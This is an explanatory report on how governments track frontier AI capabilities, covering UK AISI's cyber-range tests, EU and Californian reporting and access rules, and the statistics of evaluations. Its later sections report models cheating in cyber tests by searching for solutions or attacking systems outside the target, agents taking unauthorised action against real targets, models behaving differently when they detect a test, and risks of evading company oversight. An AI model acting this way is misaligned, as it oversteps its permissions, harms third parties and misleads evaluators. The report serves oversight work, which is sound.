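# How well governments can track frontier AI capabilities, including reasoning models, AI agents and decentralised training

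## What does it mean for a government to track frontier AI?

Tracking frontier AI means finding out what the most capable AI systems can do, how quickly that is changing and who can build them. A government needs to do this repeatedly, and early enough to act on what it learns. Governments already track inflation and epidemics in a similar way. AI is harder to track because private companies build the most capable systems, test them first and largely decide how much to publish about them.

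Several kinds of government decision depend on knowing what AI systems can do. A security agency that wants to warn hospitals and banks needs to know how well AI systems can break into computer networks. A legislature that wants to regulate only the riskiest models needs a way to identify them. Export officials who restrict the sale of advanced chips assume a link between chips and capability, and they need to check that the link still holds. A tax office or a health service wants to know whether a system is good enough for its own work. And if an AI system causes an emergency, the people responding may have only hours to learn what it can do.

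In April 2026 the British government issued a security warning based on a test result. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had evaluated Mythos, a model announced by the US AI company Anthropic. About a week after the announcement, ministers told companies in the *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* that the institute had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. They added that the institute estimated frontier capabilities were now doubling every four months, compared with an earlier figure of eight.

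The government asked firms to take the same steps as they would against ordinary cyber threats, such as getting a basic security certificate and signing up for official early warnings, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. The test result made the government's message more urgent but hardly changed its advice. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the security technologist Bruce Schneier and others thought early claims about Mythos risked overstating the immediate threat, and that UK AISI had stressed significant limitations that complicate any comparison with real attacks. Still, a public body had tested a new model and ministers had acted on the finding within days, which the British government could not have done three years earlier.

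### How developers make a frontier model, and how others measure it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023) similarly defined frontier models as versatile, highly capable models whose abilities equal or surpass those of the most advanced models of the day. A model that was at the frontier two years ago is probably ordinary now, and a government that has understood it has to start again with its successors.

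Developers make such a model in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network (in effect a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights) processes an enormous body of text, and often images, repeatedly predicting what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next ones. The resulting network has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. In post-training, the developer makes it useful by training it on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

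The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) synthesised the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI with contributions from over 100 experts. According to heise online's news summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, it found that improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training, the second stage of development. This makes the frontier harder to track. A developer can keep improving a model after the large initial training run, so a test result may describe a version that the developer has already replaced.

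Training and running an AI model both take arithmetic, which people in the field call compute. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to make a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as a multiplication. Inference compute is the arithmetic a finished model uses to answer a question or do a task. A developer pays for training once, but inference costs money every time the model is used. Whoever runs the model can often choose to use more compute on a hard problem and get a better answer.

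A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. A capability evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it usually does or is allowed to do. It may include benchmarks, but a specialist might also spend days trying to get dangerous laboratory advice out of a model, or the model might try to break into a practice network.

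Who holds a model's parameters also matters. Some developers publish them, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Others keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access through a programming interface (API). Officials can test an open-weight model on their own machines without asking anyone. But nobody can recall the model once it is published, so a government that first sees it on publication day cannot influence the release.

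### From a proposal to the first institutes

The case for governments monitoring AI themselves predates ChatGPT. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) pointed to unpleasant surprises such as facial recognition and deepfakes (convincing faked video), which had spread through mostly unregulated markets before officials had examined them properly. Governments relied on convening experts occasionally, which was too haphazard and too slow. Whittlestone and Clark thought governments could have foreseen much of what happened, because these technologies had been in research for well over a decade and the field routinely published figures on its own progress.

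Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic distinguished measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is doing so continually so that changes become visible. They wanted governments to do both for AI systems already on the market. As an example, they cited a 2019 study in which NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups. They proposed running such tests continuously. They also wanted governments to track AI research through publication counts, benchmark results, dataset sizes and the amount of compute behind new results. They thought compute could give early warning because it correlated with capability in language models, so officials who knew where large amounts of it were in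 use would know who was likely to produce the next powerful system.

They thought governments could contract out parts of the work but should set the objectives and keep the core data and tools in-house. That would tie the results to policy and, over time, build up public-sector staff who understand the technology. They predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would fund their own measurement schemes that suited commercial interests.

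In one respect, practice now goes further than Whittlestone and Clark's proposal, which ruled out privileged access to company information. Under the proposal, officials would see only what an ordinary customer could see, so they could not examine a model before its release or one that a company keeps for internal use.

*Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study by Elliot Jones and colleagues for the Ada Lovelace Institute, concluded that the UK government still lacked the tools to follow AI developments. The study, supported by the government's digital department, looked at who was tracking AI instead. Investors and Stanford University published annual surveys, which went out of date quickly. Epoch, a research non-profit, kept a database of over 500 notable models, but it had to estimate whatever developers did not disclose, and it missed unreleased models. A public database of AI incidents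 relied on news stories and volunteers. OpenAI had published its technical report on GPT-4, then its flagship model, without giving the model's size, its training compute or the make-up of its training data.

Jones and colleagues were also wary of using benchmarks to guide policy. If test questions end up in the training data, by accident or otherwise, a model can score highly without being able to do similar tasks elsewhere. In their view, a government could mainly add legal power to existing efforts, since it can require companies to report information they would rather keep private. They suggested starting with small pilots: a national record of AI harms, regular figures on compute use, and a request that developers give notice of large training runs.

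By then ministers had set money aside, though at first for a different purpose. In April 2023 the UK government's press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. It was to build "sovereign" British capability in foundation models, which are trained on huge volumes of data and can serve many purposes, and to spread their use through the economy and public services. The press release treated safety mainly as a condition of public trust. That July, Clark's *What should the UK’s £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, written in a personal capacity rather than for Anthropic, urged the taskforce to concentrate on evaluating frontier models.

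It did move that way in September, when it became the Frontier AI Taskforce under its chair, the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. Its job was to build a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier. According to Hogarth's first progress report (2023), the responsible department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants when he arrived in June, and one of them was a frontier AI researcher, a doctoral student who had paused his thesis. Eleven weeks later the taskforce had a small team, and Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised it deep access to their models.

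The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission to "minimise surprise" to Britain and the rest of the world from sudden progress in AI. It was to evaluate advanced systems, do research on safety and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions about release. Markson's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023) reported that the taskforce's other work, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability, stayed in the department. This separated the work of testing AI from the work of promoting it, though both remained under the same minister.

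Almost eight months after the taskforce started, the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before their release. By May 2024 it had more than 30, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). It had published its first test results, on models already available to the public, and released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. The United States also had an institute, and the two countries had signed an agreement for their institutes to work together on testing. Ministers had just announced an initial partnership with Canada.

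### Capability, use, harm and compute

These early plans conflated several things a government might measure: capability, use, harm and compute. In hacking, for example, capability is whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and how reliably. Use is the number of people who do this with it, which may be small because the developer has restricted access to a few approved customers, or because most of its millions of users want help with tasks such as writing emails. Harm is the number and cost of the resulting break-ins, which depend as much on everyone's defences as on the model. Compute is an input that can be measured before the model exists.

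Testers measure capability directly, while figures on use come from surveys or companies' customer and revenue records. Records of harm come from incident reports, which arrive after the damage. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that these reports cover spectacular public failures more than small, pervasive ones. Compute is easier to monitor than data or talent, but it is only a proxy. The same study warned that more efficient methods or new designs could weaken the link between compute and capability, and the shift towards post-training is a reason to take that warning seriously.

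Of these, capability is the most useful for a government that wants warning, because tests can reveal it before anyone has misused the model. But it is a poor guide to how much damage will follow. As the AI Security Institute pointed out in 2024, many risks come from the setting in which people deploy a model, so someone also has to assess how resilient society is.

### Six requirements

A government would need to meet six requirements to track frontier AI well. The requirements, listed below, draw on the history above, but no law or treaty sets them out. Later sections use them to assess the United Kingdom, the European Union, the United States and others.

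First, governments need access to information. Officials need to use the strongest models themselves, preferably before release, and to know what companies are building and running internally, whether companies disclose this voluntarily or because the law requires it. Clark ranked model access above every other priority, and guessed that an API would be enough for about 90 per cent of the analysis.

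Second, a government needs skill in testing. A weak result may mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the tester was bad at elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and compute to bring out a model's full ability. Some models can also now tell a test from real use and behave differently, according to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

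Third, tracking involves trend analysis. Ministers can learn little from a single score about how much time they have, however good the test. For that they need comparable measurements over months and years, and some idea of how far to trust the trend.

Fourth, tracking frontier AI takes staff and money. The posts Clark listed for the British taskforce add up to 15 to 20 people, mostly engineers and researchers, and he expected a body without such people to end up believing whatever industry told it. They are expensive to recruit because the companies being tested also want to hire them.

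Fifth, independence. The Frontier AI Taskforce wanted a neutral party to do the testing so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". Lobbying can erode that neutrality, and so can dependence on voluntary access, which gives a tester a reason to stay on good terms with the company. (Clark, who warned the taskforce about capture by vested interests, works for one of the companies it was set up to test.)

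Finally, tracking requires a route from findings to decisions. Whittlestone and Clark thought the natural way for their proposal to fail was to create a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government", and they advised starting with projects that a policy team had asked for. An institute on the British model faces this risk because it has no say over releases, so its results matter only if a minister, a regulator or the company itself acts on them.

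## What information does a government need, and how can it get it?

A government that tests only publicly available models learns about each one at the same time as everyone else. To learn about models earlier and test them properly, officials need information held mostly by the companies that develop them.

Access to a model before release helps only if officials have time to test it and someone can still act on the results. Officials also need a version without safeguards. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters, so a tester who asks one for help with a pathogen mostly learns how well the safeguards work. Testing a version without them shows what the model could do for someone who stole it or found a way around its safeguards.

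Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Testers want to read this text because it can show how the model reached its answer and whether it recognised that it was being tested, but customers often get only a summary. The developer's own test results matter too, since they may come from tests that a government lacks the staff or expertise to run.

Even full access to a finished model would not show a tester everything a government needs to know. Officials also need to know about a developer's compute plans, which give a rough idea of what it will build next. They need to know about internal deployment, which is the developer's own use of models it has not released, and about incidents, including near misses.

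### Testing from outside and asking for more

Officials can test any public model through its API without the developer's permission. They can send prompts and read answers, but they cannot look inside the model or switch off its safeguards. With an open-weight model, they can also examine its internal activity and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer need not know what they tried. In both cases, officials see only what a company has chosen to release.

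A government can get more information by asking companies for it. Three leading companies promised the UK government early access to their models, but the promise lacked practical detail. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone suggested a voluntary pilot based on "training run reports". Companies would send a report before training a large model, update it during training, and complete it before and after release. Ideally, the government would have at least a month's notice of both the training run and the release.

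Each report would list every evaluation the company had run, with the results, and give the amount of compute and the number, type and location of the chips. Whittlestone's earlier proposal with Clark had ruled out privileged access of this kind. She and Mulani now argued that even early access to a model could not replace the reports, because reports could cover tests the government could not run, include facts nobody can learn by using a model, and arrive before training finished. They thought a policy manager and two subject experts could run the pilot.

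*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), whose lead author did the work at Google DeepMind, proposes who should receive which information from AI developers. Only governments would get details of training runs and planned applications, which are commercially sensitive. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed their own reports. The government recipient would need to keep secrets, understand the material, have the authority to act on it and be independent. Kolt and colleagues expected governments to need considerable time to develop all of these qualities.

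Voluntary agreements can give a government access to almost anything, including unreleased models and versions without safeguards. They can also be set up quickly because they don't require a new law. But the company decides which version testers see and for how long, and it can decline to take part if it has something to hide.

### Compute as a legal trigger

A reporting law has to specify which models it covers, preferably by a criterion that developers can check before training starts. Legislators have mostly used training compute. The European Union's AI Act singles out general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. *Article 51* presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" required for this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

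For most language models, a simple rule gives the approximate compute used in pre-training:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those count.)

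A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is well above the EU line but about a third of California's. With the same amount of text, a model would cross the EU line at about 110 billion parameters and California's at about 1.1 trillion.

The legal totals include compute that this formula leaves out. A recital to the AI Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune a model before release. California counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The formula could therefore put a model below a legal threshold that it actually exceeds. Many developers withhold the figures needed for even this simple calculation, so governments depend largely on each developer's own count.

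### What the European Union can demand

The AI Act requires companies to report on their models and also gives officials a right to examine them. Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the high-impact condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Because developers budget for compute in advance, this notice can come before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

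Once a model is in this class, its provider must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into procedures. Signing the code is voluntary. It gives companies a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, though under its terms following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

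Signatories must write a Safety and Security Framework, a document describing how they manage risk. They must confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Within five business days of confirming it, they must give unredacted access to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. For each systemic risk they divide into tiers, they must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. These estimates could help a government anticipate future models, although companies make the estimates themselves and may give broad ranges.

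The results for a particular model go into a separate Model Report, which signatories must submit to the AI Office before placing the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). This may leave officials little time to act before release. Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an existing one or they cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that these evaluators should have adequate access, which may include the model's internal activity, its chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. That covers several things a government tester would want, but the provider engages the evaluators, which may be private organisations.

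If the reports are not enough, *Article 91* allows the Commission to demand the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about a model and its training. But with any such request, officials have to know what to ask for.

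Article 92 allows the AI Office to run its own evaluation of a model, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It can do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, or when the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The article does not give the Office a standing right to test every model before release.

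The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets officials request access to model weights and the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Officials may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. They may also require the company to turn off logging of their activity, so that the company can't learn the tests. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie breach of the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin.

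Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaches the Act's relevant provisions, refuses to supply information or gives a false or incomplete answer, fails to take measures the Commission has requested, or refuses access for an evaluation. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026, but it says its first choice is informal technical dialogue with companies.

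### Reporting duties in the United States

The US federal government had its own reporting requirement for AI companies for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report on their training of powerful "dual-use" models, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. According to Kolt and colleagues, the requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of genetic sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Federal testers have since relied on agreements with the companies.

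Some states have passed laws instead. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties fall on "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results and how far third parties were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security details.

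SB 53 requires companies to describe their own work, but it gives state officials no power to test a model or demand access to one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with revenue in the billions. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company takes on some legal risk if it publishes a reassuring summary that is wrong.

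New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and evaluators inside the company

Incident reports show how models behave in real conditions, which tests can only imitate. Under the EU's Code, signatories must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The Code also calls for companies to keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, because evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time they notice a problem. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* reports that the Commission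 has published a standard form. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can also report suspected breaches to officials through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Many near misses would therefore go unreported, although they give a government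 the most warning for the least harm. Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to report them.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has left out of its reports. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing covered employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Governments can't count on whistleblowing, because it depends on someone seeing the problem and being willing to risk their career.

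An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside a company for months or longer, with nearly the same access as its staff. The evaluator can follow a model through development, see which tests the company dropped and learn how employees use unreleased systems. Other industries have precedents for this kind of access. Kolt and colleagues point out that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology extensively and that financial regulators have privileged access to new products. None of the laws described here requires companies to host evaluators permanently, though the EU's access rules could give an official much the same view during an investigation.

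Embedded evaluators may come to depend on the company's goodwill, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them from telling a government what they have seen. The EU's rules for the experts it appoints offer a partial model for keeping evaluators independent. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the past 12 months.

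| Route | What it reveals | What it misses | Legal basis or example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models and open weights | What released models can do; with open weights, also their inner workings and abilities without safeguards | Unreleased models, company plans, internal use | None needed |
| Voluntary agreements | Potentially anything, including models before release | Whatever the company declines to share | Company pledges to the UK and US governments |
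| Statutory reporting | Large training runs, risk assessments, risk-management plans | Facts the law does not list; errors in the company's own account | AI Act, Article 52; SB 53; Executive Order 14110 until January 2025 |
| Compulsory requests | Documents, weights, source code, staff-level access | Problems officials do not know to ask about | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 |
| Embedded evaluators | Development and internal use as they happen | Other companies; anything the evaluator may not pass on | No standing duty in these laws |
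| Incident reports | Failures in real conditions | Early warning; many near misses | EU Code: 2–15 days; SB 53: 15 days or 24 hours; RAISE Act: 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Concealment and broken commitments | Anything staff do not notice or dare not report | SB 53; EU whistleblower directive |

### Why internal deployment is the largest blind spot

Most of what officials cannot see about a model becomes easier to find out once the company releases it, but the company can keep internal deployment hidden for as long as it likes. At any moment, the most capable model is probably one that the public cannot use yet, and its developer may already be using it to write software and do research. Mulani and Whittlestone warned that the delay between developing a capability and announcing it might grow as companies did more safety work before release. Careful testing could therefore leave governments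 further behind unless companies let them take part.

A model can also cause harm before anyone outside the company developing it has access. A spy or criminal might steal the weights. The model might misuse permissions employees have given it, or evade the company's oversight. It may also speed up the company's research, so that its successor arrives earlier than outsiders expect. A government that tracks only released models would notice the faster progress without knowing what caused it.

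Many legal duties begin at release, and it is unclear how far the AI Act applies before then. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping beforehand. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that an exception for purely internal use does not cover the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. This reading relies on a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but does not create a duty. A company that used a model only for its own research and never sold it could argue that it had no duties to the Commission.

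The Code partly addresses this for the companies that sign it. They must consider the models they are developing or using as well as those they sell, and run lighter evaluations at set points throughout development. But they need to complete the full risk assessment only before they put a model on the market, or when certain conditions arise later.

California's law deals with the problem more directly. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Their published frameworks must also cover this risk, and the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. But officials get only a summary of the company's own assessment, so they may not learn how capable the model is. The law also authorises the state to pass incident and whistleblower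 reports to the federal government but has no such provision for the internal-use summaries, so the federal testers best able to interpret them may never see them.

### Should access be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory access argue that voluntary disclosure has been too uneven. The California Legislature found that some developers reported too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public, even though the major ones already published safety frameworks. A legal duty applies even to the least cooperative company, which may be the one officials most need to know about. Deeper access also makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability hidden by safeguards or limited tools.

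The most serious practical objection is security. A frontier model's weights are valuable to rival companies and hostile states, and each new copy or connection creates another opportunity to steal them. Details of training methods could also leak. Governments can reduce the risk by testing on the company's own machines and restricting who sees the results. SB 53 exempts incident, internal-use and whistleblower reports from public records requests, and limits access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need. These measures help, but a government should probably not hold such material unless it can protect it.

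Requiring companies to provide information also burdens them, especially if several authorities ask for the same information in different formats. SB 53 addresses this by letting California accept a federal incident-reporting regime in place of its own if the federal standards are at least as strict. Compute thresholds and revenue tests exempt most small companies.

Companies might also cooperate less once cooperation is mandatory. Mulani and Whittlestone worried that developers would avoid tests that might reveal risks if they had to report the results, and that mandatory or duplicated requests could reduce the amount and quality of what companies shared. They suggested promising companies that officials would use the information only in specified ways, and possibly protecting them from liability. This objection is stronger against reporting duties than against access. A company can avoid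 reporting a bad result by not running the test, but this helps it less if officials can run the test themselves. Officials still need the company's engineers to explain how the system works and to get the best out of it, and engineers who want to help will give better answers.

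## How is a model's capability tested, and when can the result be trusted?

Officials with access to a model still have to work out what it can do. In a typical capability evaluation, testers choose a risk, design tasks relevant to it, bring out the model's ability, run the test several times, score the runs, compare the scores with human performance and interpret the results. A mistake at any of these steps can make a dangerous model look harmless or a mediocre one look dangerous.

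### A simulated network attack, step by step

In April 2026, the British government warned of the risk that an AI system could break into a company's network without a skilled person guiding it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the evaluation that preceded the warning.

UK AISI's older tests only partly covered this. Many were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each task tests a specific skill in isolation, while a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines.

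The institute therefore built a cyber range, a practice network that testers can attack safely. The range, called The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The range has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how the model would do against a well-run security team.

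To elicit the model's capabilities, the testers told it to attack, gave it access to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Its results were still improving at that limit, so the institute expected them to improve further with more tokens.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The institute ran ten attempts and recorded whether the model took over the network and how many of the attack's 32 steps it completed. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of the 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps helps to separate a model that nearly succeeds from one that makes little progress. But the steps are unlikely to be equally hard, so completing 22 doesn't mean a model has two-thirds of an attacker's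 skill.

A human baseline shows how demanding the task is. The institute estimated that people would need 20 hours for the whole attack. Such figures are often rough. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed human experts on just over a third of its narrower cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. (It uses these times to calculate time horizons, which track how the length of task that models can complete changes.)

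The last step is to judge what the results show. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the institute did not take the failure as strong evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

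In May the institute reported that a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

### What ten runs can show

It is tempting to say that the model's success rate doubled between the two reports. Ten attempts are too few to support that. Suppose each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that the attempts don't affect each other. Then:

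P(k successes in 10 attempts) = C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of values of p that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 successes out of 10, the lower end is the value of p at which three or more successes would happen 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper end is the value at which three or fewer would happen that often.

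| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 (hypothetical) | 0% | 0–31% |
| 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview, April) | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 (newer checkpoint, May) | 60% | 26–88% |
| 30 of 100 (hypothetical) | 30% | 21–40% |

The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap widely. If both versions were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. The newer checkpoint is probably better, because it also completed a range that its predecessor had failed, but these runs don't show by how much. Ten runs are also too few to rank models that perform similarly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 2 out of 10 on The Last Ones, while the institute's May report put the score at 3 out of 10. Neither figure shows that GPT-5.5 is weaker than Mythos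 Preview.

Ten runs are much better at showing that a model can do something at all, since one genuine success is enough. Ten failures are less conclusive, because the model could still have a success rate of up to 31 per cent. This matters because an attacker may be able to keep trying. With a 30 per cent chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 97 per cent (1 − 0.7^10). With a 7 per cent chance per attempt, it is still about 50 per cent. On a real network, though, the early failures might alert the defenders.

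The intervals also reflect only chance variation between runs on this particular range. More runs would narrow them but would not show how the model would do on a network with a different design. Testing on more networks is one remedy. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduced eight ranges with 156 internal machines in total. In its tests, AI systems performed inconsistently across repeated runs and often missed hidden ways in.

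### Weak elicitation, faulty questions and leaked answers

Small choices by the tester can greatly change a score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from UK AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks and let them submit more than one answer to each problem. This raised scores by between 6 and 17 percentage points over the first answer alone, depending on the benchmark. Larger compute budgets also raised scores on some benchmarks.

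The largest gain was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Scores rose 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. The more relevant figure depends on the risk. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but a novice following laboratory advice may not discover a mistake for days. The study also gave credit if any of the model's answers was correct, which overstates the ability of a model that can't identify which one is right.

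Benchmark problems are sometimes flawed. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 software problems, scores a model's code by running automatic tests on it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. The unaudited problems are probably flawed less often, because models had less trouble with them.

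The audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. This raises scores, while faulty tests lower them, so an official looking at the final percentage can't tell how far the two errors cancel out. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Keeping test questions private reduces leaks but doesn't prevent errors in them. The research non-profit Epoch keeps most of FrontierMath, its benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, private. In June 2026 it issued a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems and left 43 in the hardest tier, which had started with 50. Scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable.

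A model can also get a right answer in a way the test was not meant to allow. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, UK AISI found that all five models it examined broke the rules in some of its cyber tests. Mythos Preview did so least often, in 7.8 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.4 most often, in 14.1 per cent. For example, the models searched for solutions online or attacked systems outside the target. Counting such runs as successes would overstate a model's ability. Asking the models afterwards didn't solve the problem, because they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

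### Safeguards and saturated tests

A developer's safeguards can hide a model's ability, so UK AISI often tests with them switched off, which carries its own risk. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that in July 2026 the institute ran a cyber evaluation 122 times with live internet access and misuse filters disabled. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real targets outside the test.

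For a later test, the institute kept the safeguards off but cut off internet access. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has much stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The public versions of the newer models have guardrails against cyberattacks, so testing only those versions might have missed this ability.

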